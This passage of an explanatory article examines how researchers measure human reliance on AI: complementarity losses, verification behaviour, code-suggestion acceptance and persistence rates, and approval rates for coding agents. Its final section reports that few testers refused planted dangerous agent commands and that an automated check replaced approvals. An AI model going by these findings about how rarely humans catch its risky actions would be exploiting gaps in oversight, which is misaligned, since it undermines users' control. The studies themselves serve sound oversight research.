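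Dividing by the value of complementation also makes the losses unstable. If the user had been right in five of the ten low-confidence disagreements instead of six, low-confidence advice would be right half the time, and the rational user could do no better than always following the AI, at 81%. The value of complementation would then be zero and both losses undefined. If the user had been right in seven, the value of complementation would double to 4 points and reliance loss would halve to 1.02. The losses in the hotel review experiment call for the same caution, because the rational benchmark there was barely above the baseline. Reporting the losses in percentage points as well (4.08 and 1.92 for the user in the example) avoids the division.

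Finally, the two losses measure how well a person chooses between their own prediction and the AI's, but not how accurate their own predictions are. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, and with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Fok and Weld use the example to criticize outcome-graded reliance, on which both people score almost perfectly. Both would also have a reliance loss and a discrimination loss of zero.

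### Whether users could have known the odds

The rational user knows that high-confidence advice is right in 84% of disagreements, which a real user may have no way of finding out. Hullman's blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) presents her argument with Kale and Hartline that researchers can attribute participants' losses in an experiment to bias only if they gave participants the information needed to work out the best decision.

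*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes a decision-maker knows exactly how her information, the AI's information and the truth are related. Access to an AI can never make her worse off, since she can always ignore it. Within that model, if a person and an AI fail to do better together, the person must be combining their information badly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) drops the assumption that she knows these relationships. Even a rational decision-maker then struggles to find a rule that makes real use of the AI and is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it, unless she assumes enough about the AI's performance.

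In the example, the user could have avoided losing 4 of the 6 points by following the AI in every disagreement, and she needed to know only that the AI was right 80% of the time and she was right 65% of the time. With two options, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the more accurate side must be right in most of them. To gain the other 2 points, she also had to know how informative the confidence display was, which she could learn only from feedback or from someone who had the data. It seems fair to call the loss of the 4 points a failure of judgment if she knew both accuracy figures, but the loss of the other 2 may reflect a lack of information.

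*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also finds that an AI adds less when the person is more expert or when its information overlaps with hers. For an expert who is more accurate than the AI, the value it adds equals the value of complementation. Because her losses are divided by this especially small value, they are a poor basis for comparing experts with novices.

### From choices to information

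Limiting people to two predictions is a poor fit for numerical estimates, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, since a person can settle between her own figure and the AI's. A later paper by the same group removes this restriction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much a piece of information could improve on decisions already made:

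value of V given decisions D = R(D and V) − R(D).

R is now the best expected payoff from any decision rule that uses the information in brackets. In the 100 decisions, adding the AI's advice and confidence to the user's initial answers raises the best possible accuracy by 17 points, from 65% to 82%. Adding the user's answers to what the AI provides raises it by only 2 points, from 80% to 82%. (These figures assume that the confidence display adds nothing useful when the user and the AI agree.) The measure is in units of payoff, so it does not become unstable when the gain is small. It can also be used to compare AI models before anyone redesigns an interface. In an online experiment, people's decisions improved more with a model that offered more information beyond their own judgments. They also improved more when a standard explanation was paired with one that highlighted this information.

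*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a precursor to that paper, notes that such values describe what an ideal decision-maker could gain. Real people may be unable to use the information even when someone points it out. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to text by training a language model to identify useful signals that the existing decisions don't reflect.

Some later work has adopted the decision-theoretic definition of appropriate reliance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) defends it, arguing that any definition must allow for the limited information people have when they decide. But the conventional definition remains in use. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats following right advice and ignoring wrong advice as optimal. Raees and Papangelis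 write that accepting everything from a highly accurate system is mere compliance, not appropriate reliance.

The disagreement is clearest if the AI in the example shows no confidence level. A rational user would then follow it in all 35 disagreements and score 80%, the best she could do. She would also adopt all 10 AI errors she had initially avoided, so an insurer that employed her to catch the AI's mistakes would get no benefit from her work. The insurer could change the payoff rule to reflect this concern by penalizing errors taken from the AI more heavily than the user's own. If the penalty is more than 2.5 times as large, the rational user keeps her own answer in every disagreement, and the appropriate reliance level falls from 100% to zero.

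## Verification behavior

Verification behavior means actions that could reveal an error in AI output, such as opening a source, running a test or searching elsewhere. The rational user in the previous section has only her own answer, the AI's answer and the AI's confidence, so she can only judge which answer is more likely to be right. A real clerk can often look something up. If the assistant recommends paying a claim for a burst pipe, she can read the relevant clause in the policy.

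Logs record many of these actions, but not what the person learned from them or how much checking the case needed. Automation researchers have come closest to determining the latter.

### What operators checked and what they needed to check

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an alarm came on, and for most participants an automated aid identified the cause. They could check this diagnosis against readings from tanks, valves and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and disappeared again ten seconds later, so the log recorded every reading they opened.

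The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings and harder ones needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two adjustments to the system, to distinguish between two possible causes. For each fault, the researchers could then calculate

verification score = necessary checks made ÷ all necessary checks.

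Checks counted only if they were made before the operator ordered a repair. Manzey and colleagues credit the approach to a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey.

Suppose a diagnosis needs four readings, and operators are scored on the share of those four they open. An operator who opens three of them and five irrelevant ones scores 0.75, while one who opens only the four needed scores 1. A count of clicks would rank the first operator higher, with eight clicks to the second's four.

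A verification score depends on which readings the researcher counts as necessary. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that participants made 93.5% of the strictly necessary checks and that this share held steady over three 40-minute blocks, while participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Counting both kinds of readings would make participants look increasingly complacent, even though by the stricter standard they were becoming more efficient.

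Participants also checked less when checking took more work. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the intermediate ones and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, most participants whose aid would also carry out the repair opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments.

Operators can check for faults when an aid reports none, as well as verify the diagnoses it gives. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar simulation and let half of their participants experience two missed alarms during training. Afterwards, while the aid reported no fault, this group opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only been told failures were possible. When the aid did give a diagnosis, the two groups checked it equally thoroughly. The equivalent of checking for missed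 faults with a chat assistant is looking for what an answer leaves out, such as an exclusion elsewhere in the policy.

Researchers can seldom calculate a score of this kind for chat assistants. The simulation had nine possible malfunctions with known symptoms, and participants could see the evidence only through clicks that the researchers logged. A chatbot's answer about mold damage might contain a dozen claims, each needing different evidence. The clerk might need only one clause to check a claim, might find enough evidence in any of several documents, or might already know the answer. She might also check the claim on paper or ask a colleague.

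A standard is easier to set for work that follows a fixed pattern. An insurer could require its clerks to check the policy clause, the date of the loss and the plumber's report for every water-damage claim, and score them on whether they opened all three. It could not write such a list for every question its clerks might ask a chatbot.

### When a check is worth making

Even a complete list of necessary checks doesn't settle whether they are worth the effort. On a spacecraft they presumably are. For everyday questions, the average benefit of a check is

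time saved = error rate × chance of detecting an error × time lost per error.

Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error wastes 30 minutes of the user's time. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes on average. If it takes 2 minutes, the user is better off accepting the answer unchecked. Checking would save time overall if the error rate rose above 8.3% or the time lost per uncaught error rose above 50 minutes.

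She can do better still if she has some idea which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers look doubtful to her, and these include four of the five errors.

| What she checks (invented figures) | Time spent checking | Time saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| All 100 answers | 200 minutes | 120 minutes | 80 minutes lost |
| The 20 doubtful answers | 40 minutes | 96 minutes | 56 minutes gained |

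The best of these policies has a checking rate of 20%, which might look negligent on a dashboard. If a manager required her to check everything, the extra checking would take more time than it saved. But checking 20% only makes sense if she chooses well which answers to check. If she chose 20 at random, she would spend 40 minutes checking to save 24.

The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If the clerk loses 30 minutes to an error and the policyholder loses another five hours, the average saving rises to 13.2 minutes and she should check every answer. A clerk who considers only her own time will check too little from the policyholder's point of view, though not by her own standards.

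### Traces that resemble checking

Without a list of required checks, researchers usually count actions that look like checking. These counts can miss careful work and include actions unrelated to finding errors.

| Trace | How someone may check without leaving it | How it may appear without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Source opened | She already knows the document | She leaves the page unread |
| Time on a response | She is an expert and spots the error at once | She has left her desk |
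| Follow-up question | She finds the answer herself | She wants a friendlier tone |
| Outside search | She asks a colleague or uses her phone | She has started another task |
| Test run | She finds the fault by reading the code | The test doesn't cover the faulty part |

The explanations in the first column are easy to overuse. An expert who leaves no trace may have checked the answer in her head, but her expertise doesn't guarantee that she did. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as novices, particularly when several tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not overcome it. Catching errors the researcher knows about is better evidence that someone checks mentally.

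Researchers need to compare a search or test with the assistant's answer before counting it as verification. A search for "burst pipe exclusion" just after the assistant has mentioned such an exclusion is probably a check, while a search for the policyholder's phone number probably isn't. The assistant's own log would contain neither search. Suppose an assistant writes a function that should subtract a customer's deductible from a payment. A test that uses a deductible of zero will pass even if the function never subtracts anything, so running it could not reveal that error.

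### Opening sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that recorded source clicks by 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one prepared response from an imaginary assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included three source links.

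| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Opened a source (Theta right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | No sources |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | No sources |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% / 27.9% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% / 22.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which suggests that they helped people tell the two apart. (The high agreement with wrong answers in the first row reflects the choice of questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly without help.)

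Most participants were well above or below the average click rate of 25.8%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. The rate also depends heavily on the setting. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher, and the click rate was 63.8%. Being observed may have made them more careful, but they were also using a real chatbot and could ask it follow-up questions.

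Pay could also have affected whether people opened sources. Everyone in the larger experiment received $3.75 regardless of their answers, and people took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source. They earned nothing for the extra time, so many may have reasonably chosen not to click. Their behavior is weak evidence about what they would do if a wrong answer cost them money.

People seem to have caught some errors just by reading the explanation, which click counts don't measure. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, answered yes but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Source clicks and time on the question did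 not differ significantly among wrong answers with contradictory explanations, consistent explanations and no explanation. The difference in agreement rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, however, and these may have been easier for other reasons.

### Time on a response and follow-up questions

Time seems a better measure of this kind of reading, but people can take less time for more than one reason. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how people treat an assistant's response after it has asked them clarifying questions. Each of 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that a neighbor could use and that could be installed within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Every participant saw one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one.

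People who had answered the questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others, and accepted more responses without changes. Everyone had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on.

| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses | 61% | 76% |
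| Accepted responses with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Opened a source | 46% of responses | 37% of responses |
| Wrote a request for changes | 54% of responses | 40% of responses |

People who answered the questions had already thought about the options, and the responses reflected the preferences they had just given. They may therefore have needed less time to read the responses, so a shorter reading time doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. Zheng and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt that it accounts for everything. A rough signal detection calculation from the acceptance rates gives a d′ of 0.56 without the questions and 0.66 with them, and a c of 0 and −0.38. With the questions, people were more willing to accept a response but apparently no worse at distinguishing good ones from bad. The comparison is imperfect, since some people asked for changes to a correct response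 because they preferred something else.

Participants also spent less time on the page where they gave their verdict (60.4 seconds compared with 81.0). This is harder to interpret as a lack of scrutiny, because only people who wanted a change had to write a request on that page.

Total review time also can't show which part of a response someone read closely. Among people who answered clarifying questions, 72% accepted the faulty paragraph when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 59% when it concerned another topic. Their review times were about the same.

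The difference in source use was not statistically significant, and source use would have been a poor measure of checking because the errors conflicted with the participant's instructions, not with the sources. If the instructions required installation within a week and the response recommended a lock that took two weeks, the source would confirm the two weeks. Someone could therefore open every source and still miss the error. The useful check was to reread the instructions, which stayed on screen beside the chat and needed no click.

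The researchers chose this kind of error after a pilot study in which 21 people each saw one response that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six people caught the broken requirement, but only one caught the contradiction. Tracking whether people opened the source might have been more informative if the errors had been contradictions, but almost nobody would have caught them.

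Follow-up questions are no easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked participants to write a question they would put to Theta or to state that they were satisfied. When Theta's answer was right, 71.4% wrote a question after a bare answer but only 12.7% after one with an explanation and sources. Many who wrote a question after a bare answer may have wanted the explanation that the others had already received, so the drop doesn't mean that people had stopped checking.

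Reading people's requests helps show whether they are checking the assistant's work. Zheng and colleagues sorted all 254 requests for changes by content, and a request could belong to more than one category. People asked the assistant to check a requirement in only 3% of cases, with or without clarifying questions. They correctly pointed out the planted error in 26% of cases without the questions and 20% with them, but the difference was not significant. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% without the questions to 11% with them, the only significant fall in any category. An analyst who only counted requests would have seen a drop from 54% to 40% and might have attributed it to less checking, but much of the drop came from people who no longer needed to explain what they liked.

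### Programmers who check after accepting

In a product log, the obvious measure of checking time is the time between when a suggestion appears and when the user clicks to accept it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can leave out in *Reading Between the Lines*. They studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, a code assistant that at the time mostly completed the lines a programmer was writing. Each programmer worked on a task for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording of the session and labeled what they had been doing between consecutive logged events. They chose from 12 activities in a scheme called CodeRec User Programming States (CUPS).

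On average, the programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Some of this happened after they had accepted the code. They might accept a line to see it with the editor's color highlighting, or accept several in a row before judging them together. In 53.2% of these cases, labeled "deferring thought" in the scheme, the programmer verified the suggestion immediately afterwards.

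| Suggestions | Average checking time before acceptance | Average including later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with thought deferred | 3.25 seconds | 15.21 seconds |
| Thought about or verified before acceptance | 3.96 seconds | 7.03 seconds |

For deferred suggestions, measuring only the time before acceptance would miss almost four-fifths of the average checking time. A few long checks raise that average, and including the time after acceptance increases the median less, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. Someone who accepts a suggestion quickly may therefore be only starting to check it, but in the product log this would look the same as a quick acceptance by someone who never looked at the code again.

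The 22.4% figure is approximate for other reasons. It excludes running or debugging code and looking up documentation, which had their own labels, although either could be a way of checking a suggestion. Including them would overcount verification, since programmers also test and look up things for code they wrote themselves. Each interval could have only one label, which had to be a typing activity if the programmer typed anything during it. A programmer who read a suggestion carefully and then started to write in the same interval would have recorded only the writing.

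These times describe Copilot in August 2022 and short tasks the researchers set, so they are of little use for predicting how long someone needs to check a program written entirely by an assistant. The finding that people check after accepting is more likely to hold, because longer output is harder to judge before trying it. Mozannar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the programmers let through, so their study can't show whether those who spent more time checking wrote better code.

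### Did people who checked more accept fewer errors?

In each of the spacecraft experiments, the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis. In the experiment with missed alarms, 74% of participants followed the false diagnosis. Those who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Bahner and colleagues had only 23 participants in this analysis, but the gap is large.

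Manzey and colleagues did not find the same gap. In their first experiment, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its false diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people working without an aid diagnosed it correctly. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The extra time might reflect more careful reading, or people may have slowed down because they noticed that something didn't fit.

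In a second experiment with 88 people, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted it. Six of them had skipped necessary checks. The other five had made them all, so they would have had perfect verification scores and been classed as careful, but four of the five could not correctly report what they had looked at, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much lower.

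Half of the participants had also received a false diagnosis at the beginning of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. More thorough checking might explain the difference, but the evidence is thin. The researchers compared checking only in the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses before the final error. Participants with an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks and those without one made 92.0%, but similar numbers followed the final false diagnosis (2 of 22 and 3 of 22). Most of the overall difference came from the groups with shorter sessions, where nobody with an early failure followed it, compared with 6 of 22 without one.

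For chat assistants, the closest evidence comes from the source clicks that Kim and colleagues recorded. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Still, 63% of those who opened a source gave Theta's wrong answer, although the sources were relevant and generally accurate. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

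Sources were randomly assigned to responses, so comparing responses with and without them gives better evidence of cause and effect. Participants saw 616 wrong answers with sources and 616 without. They answered about 169 of the questions correctly when sources were present and 120 when they were not, a gain of 49. If clicks were responsible for the whole gain, then 49 of the 57 questions that people got right after opening a source would have depended on opening it. Without sources, those people would have been right on only 8 of their 154 questions, or 5%, compared with 19.5% for all participants without sources. The links probably also helped some people who never opened them. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower and more careful thinking, which would affect people's answers even if they opened no links.

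## Acceptance and approval rates in product logs

Most companies can log what users do with each suggestion, even though they can't randomly assign sources or errors to users. For code assistants, the usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed AI suggestions that users accept. For agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, the logs record the permissions that users grant, refuse or waive in advance.

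### One suggestion and several denominators

A programmer at the insurance company starts writing a function that calculates payments. When she pauses, the editor sends her code to a model, which generates three more lines. The editor shows them in gray after her cursor, unless she has since typed something they no longer fit. She can accept them by pressing Tab, or dismiss them by pressing Escape or typing on. If she accepts them, the software can log whether the lines are still there after set intervals.

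Suppose a model generates 1,000 suggestions for a user in a month. Of these, 800 appear on her screen, and 600 stay there long enough to read. She accepts 150, and 75 of those are unchanged ten minutes later.

| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of all generated | 150/1,000 | 15% |
| Accepted, of all displayed | 150/800 | 19% |
| Accepted, of those displayed long enough to read | 150/600 | 25% |
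| Unchanged after ten minutes, of those accepted | 75/150 | 50% |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, of those displayed long enough to read | 75/600 | 12.5% |

The 15% rate matters to whoever pays for the computing. The 25% rate is closer to a measure of reliance because it excludes suggestions she had no chance to consider. But any minimum display time used to exclude them is a guess, because a three-line suggestion takes longer to read than a single word.

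Acceptance rates depend on whether they are calculated from the suggestions generated or only from those shown. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that JetBrains code editors displayed 31% of the suggestions they generated, and that users accepted 31% of those displayed, or about 10% of all suggestions generated. JetBrains also logs a "cancel rate", which counts a suggestion as cancelled if the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, but not if she keeps typing. De Moor and colleagues consider these explicit dismissals a more likely sign of frustration.

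### Acceptance, persistence and the feeling of productivity

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), an early study of GitHub Copilot, continued to track suggestions after users accepted them. It matched four weeks of logs to survey answers from 2,047 users of the free preview version, who had Copilot for their everyday programming. The researchers all worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot.

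| Event | Average per user | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Moment when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 | |
| Suggestion displayed | 1,872 | |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 | 100% |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% |
| Unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 48% |
| At least mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 76% |

Users accepted 504 of 1,872 suggestions, or 27%. Within ten minutes, about half of the accepted suggestions had changed or disappeared, but three-quarters were still there with at most modest edits. Many logs don't distinguish accepted suggestions that were kept from those that were later edited or removed. The company studied in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), for example, recorded acceptance as a yes or no, although programmers could modify the code afterwards.

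The survey asked people to rate statements about Copilot, such as that they completed tasks faster with it. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the average rating, at 0.24, of all the measures Ziegler and colleagues tried. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. This surprised them, since a suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes has presumably wasted their time. They concluded that a rough template may be as useful as a correct but obvious line that only saves typing.

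A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the ratings, and the ratings are opinions, which may be inaccurate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

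The same developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI in Cursor, a code editor, generated for them. Accepted code could still need editing. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes. The study was small and the tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown may well not apply to current tools. But it shows that a measure can track how productive people feel rather than how much they get done.

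### How much of the code the AI wrote

Companies also report the share of code that comes from AI, which can differ widely from the acceptance rate. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes the introduction of CodeCompose, Meta's internal code assistant, in spring 2023. CodeCompose made 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 developers. They accepted 22% of the suggestions displayed for at least 750 milliseconds, but 8% of their code came from CodeCompose.

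The 22% is a share of suggestions, while the 8% is a share of characters, and its denominator includes everything the developers wrote without a suggestion (but not large pastes). The two are related by

AI share of code = suggestions displayed × acceptance rate × average length of accepted suggestions ÷ all characters written.

Suppose a developer writes 10,000 characters, sees 100 suggestions and accepts 22 with an average length of 36 characters. The AI's share is 792/10,000, or about 8%. If the tool displayed twice as many suggestions and she accepted the same proportion, its share would be about 16%. Acceptance rate and the AI's share can also rank the same groups differently. At Meta, developers accepted 17% of suggestions in Rust and 22% in Python, but the AI's share of the code was 9% in Rust and 8% in Python.

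*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites more recent company claims of much higher shares of AI-generated code. Microsoft's chief executive gave 20–30% for some projects in 2025, and Google's said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. These figures and Meta's 8% don't give a reliable trend, because the companies may count different things as new code.

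Someone who accepts a suggestion may have been about to type the same thing. The share of code written by AI therefore has the same weakness as the agreement rate. It can be high even if the program would have been almost the same without the AI.

An average share can also be far from what happens in most sessions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the code that ended up in a commit (a saved version of the project). But the agent wrote more than 99% of that code in 41.1% of sessions and none of it in 25.0%, so the work was really shared in only about a third of sessions.

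### Code that stays because nobody looked

Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of all the code the agents wrote reached a commit. Excluding code that the agents themselves replaced raises the figure to 65.4%. People deleted 29.8% of the agents' code before committing, far more than they rewrote.

A larger share of code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything (65.0%) than in sessions where people and the agent shared the work (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny. Less scrutiny is hard to dismiss because, in the same study, an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that people checked the code less carefully.

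*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that developers revised human-written logging statements, the code that makes a program record what it is doing, sooner and more often than those written by agents. The study used survival analysis, which estimates what share of a group is still unchanged at each point in time. The agents' statements may have lasted longer because they were better, but an equally good explanation is that people maintain code they understand and leave the rest alone.

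### What else moves an acceptance rate

In Ziegler and colleagues' data, American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours. Much of this difference arose because different people were coding at weekends. People who mostly coded on weekdays had lower acceptance rates whenever they worked, and everyone accepted somewhat less outside their usual hours. When Ziegler and colleagues separated the time of day from users' usual habits, the time itself had little effect.

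People who stop using a tool drop out of its log, which can change the acceptance rate. Suppose two equally large groups of users see the same number of suggestions, and one accepts 30% of them while the other accepts 10%, for an overall rate of 20%. If half of the second group stops using the tool, the rate rises to 23% even though no remaining user has changed their behavior. This can't have mattered much at Meta, where less than 1% of engineers turned CodeCompose off. Surveys and voluntary logging also select users. GitHub emailed 17,420 people to get its 2,047 matched responses, and respondents had a slightly higher acceptance rate than users in general.

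The length of suggestions can affect the acceptance rate in two ways. People may be less willing to accept long suggestions, and long suggestions have more weight if an analyst counts lines instead of suggestions. For example, someone who accepts 20 of 80 one-line suggestions and 2 of 20 ten-line suggestions has accepted 22% of the suggestions but only 14% of the lines. Becker and colleagues write of accepted "generations" but describe their data as counts of suggested and accepted lines, so it isn't clear whether their 44% is a share of suggestions or of lines.

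| Tool and source | Acceptance rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, Ziegler and colleagues | 27% | Suggestions displayed |
| CodeCompose, Murali and colleagues | 22% | Suggestions displayed for at least 750 milliseconds |
| Cursor, Becker and colleagues | Under 44% | Generations, possibly counted in lines |
| JetBrains editors, de Moor and colleagues | 31% | Suggestions displayed |

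The developers in the Cursor figure also often asked for code through a chat or an agent, and people presumably accept code they have requested more readily than code that appears while they are typing. The inline tools are more alike, and their acceptance rates have stayed in a fairly narrow range. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a rate of about one-third for Copilot at the company ZoomInfo.

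### When acceptance becomes the goal

Ziegler and colleagues warned that a company could raise its acceptance rate without helping anyone, for example by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. Suppose users accept 25 of 100 suggestions. With half-length suggestions, they accept the same 25 beginnings and then the 25 endings. They reject the other 75 beginnings, so those endings never appear. The acceptance rate rises from 25% to 40% (50 of 125), even though users accept the same code.

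They therefore advised against judging quality by acceptance rate alone, though they thought it suitable for comparing small changes to a model. A year later, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an analysis of Copilot's economic effects, used acceptance rate as its indicator of impact and productivity.

JetBrains tested a more reasonable change with a similar side effect. De Moor and colleagues built a filter that hides suggestions users are likely to reject, and a trigger that decides whether to request a suggestion. They compared randomly chosen users with and without each feature. The changes below are relative, so a rise of 46.5% would take an acceptance rate from 25% to about 37%.

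| Test | Users | Acceptance rate | Share of code from completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −9.6% (not significant) |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −14.0% (not significant) |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −13.9% (not significant) |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −2.4% |

The acceptance rate went up in all four tests, while the share of code from completions went down. People were probably glad to see fewer bad suggestions, so the filter may well be an improvement. But users were getting no more of their code from the tool, and possibly less, so treating the acceptance rate as a measure of reliance would wrongly suggest that they relied on it much more.

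The trigger test also shows that suggestions are not independent events. The trigger blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think users created more openings for suggestions by changing how they worked. An estimate based on earlier logs would not have accounted for this effect.

Individual programmers can distort the acceptance rate too. If a manager rewards a high rate, the easiest way to raise it is to accept suggestions and then delete them. Measuring persistence, or how much accepted code remains, would reveal this, but rewarding persistence would discourage programmers from fixing the code they had accepted.

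### Approving what an agent does

With an agent, the programmer decides about actions as well as code. An agent asked to repair the payment function might want to install a package, run a test and delete some old files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise agents, notes that the effects of such actions may never appear in the finished code. Persistence can't measure whether someone should have allowed them. The logs offer other measures:

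approval rate = permission requests approved ÷ permission requests displayed

automatic approval rate = sessions in which the agent acts without asking ÷ all sessions

interruption rate = turns that the user stops ÷ all turns

reversal rate = agent changes that the user undoes ÷ all agent changes.

A turn is the agent's work from one user message until it stops. Deleting the agent's code, as in Baumann and colleagues' data, is one way to reverse its work, but other actions, such as sending someone a file, may be impossible to undo.

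Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company sees this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't establish that. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects only that request approves 99.9%, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests they do object to some things, though a plan also gives them more matters of taste to disagree with.

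Planted errors are better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This agrees with older research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of developers' permission decisions, concludes from earlier work that showing people a request doesn't ensure that they assess its consequences.

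Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and people may well be more careful with their own files. Even so, the approval rate was a poor measure of how well the testers supervised, because a 97% rate could be consistent with excellent supervision, but their detection rate was 13.6%.

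Approval rates also depend on which requests people are still asked to approve. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Suppose someone approves 97 of 100 requests, then writes a rule covering 60 routine ones that she always approves. Her approval rate drops to 92.5% (37 of 40), which makes her look more skeptical even though her decisions about the same commands haven't changed.

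### Less supervision or a different kind

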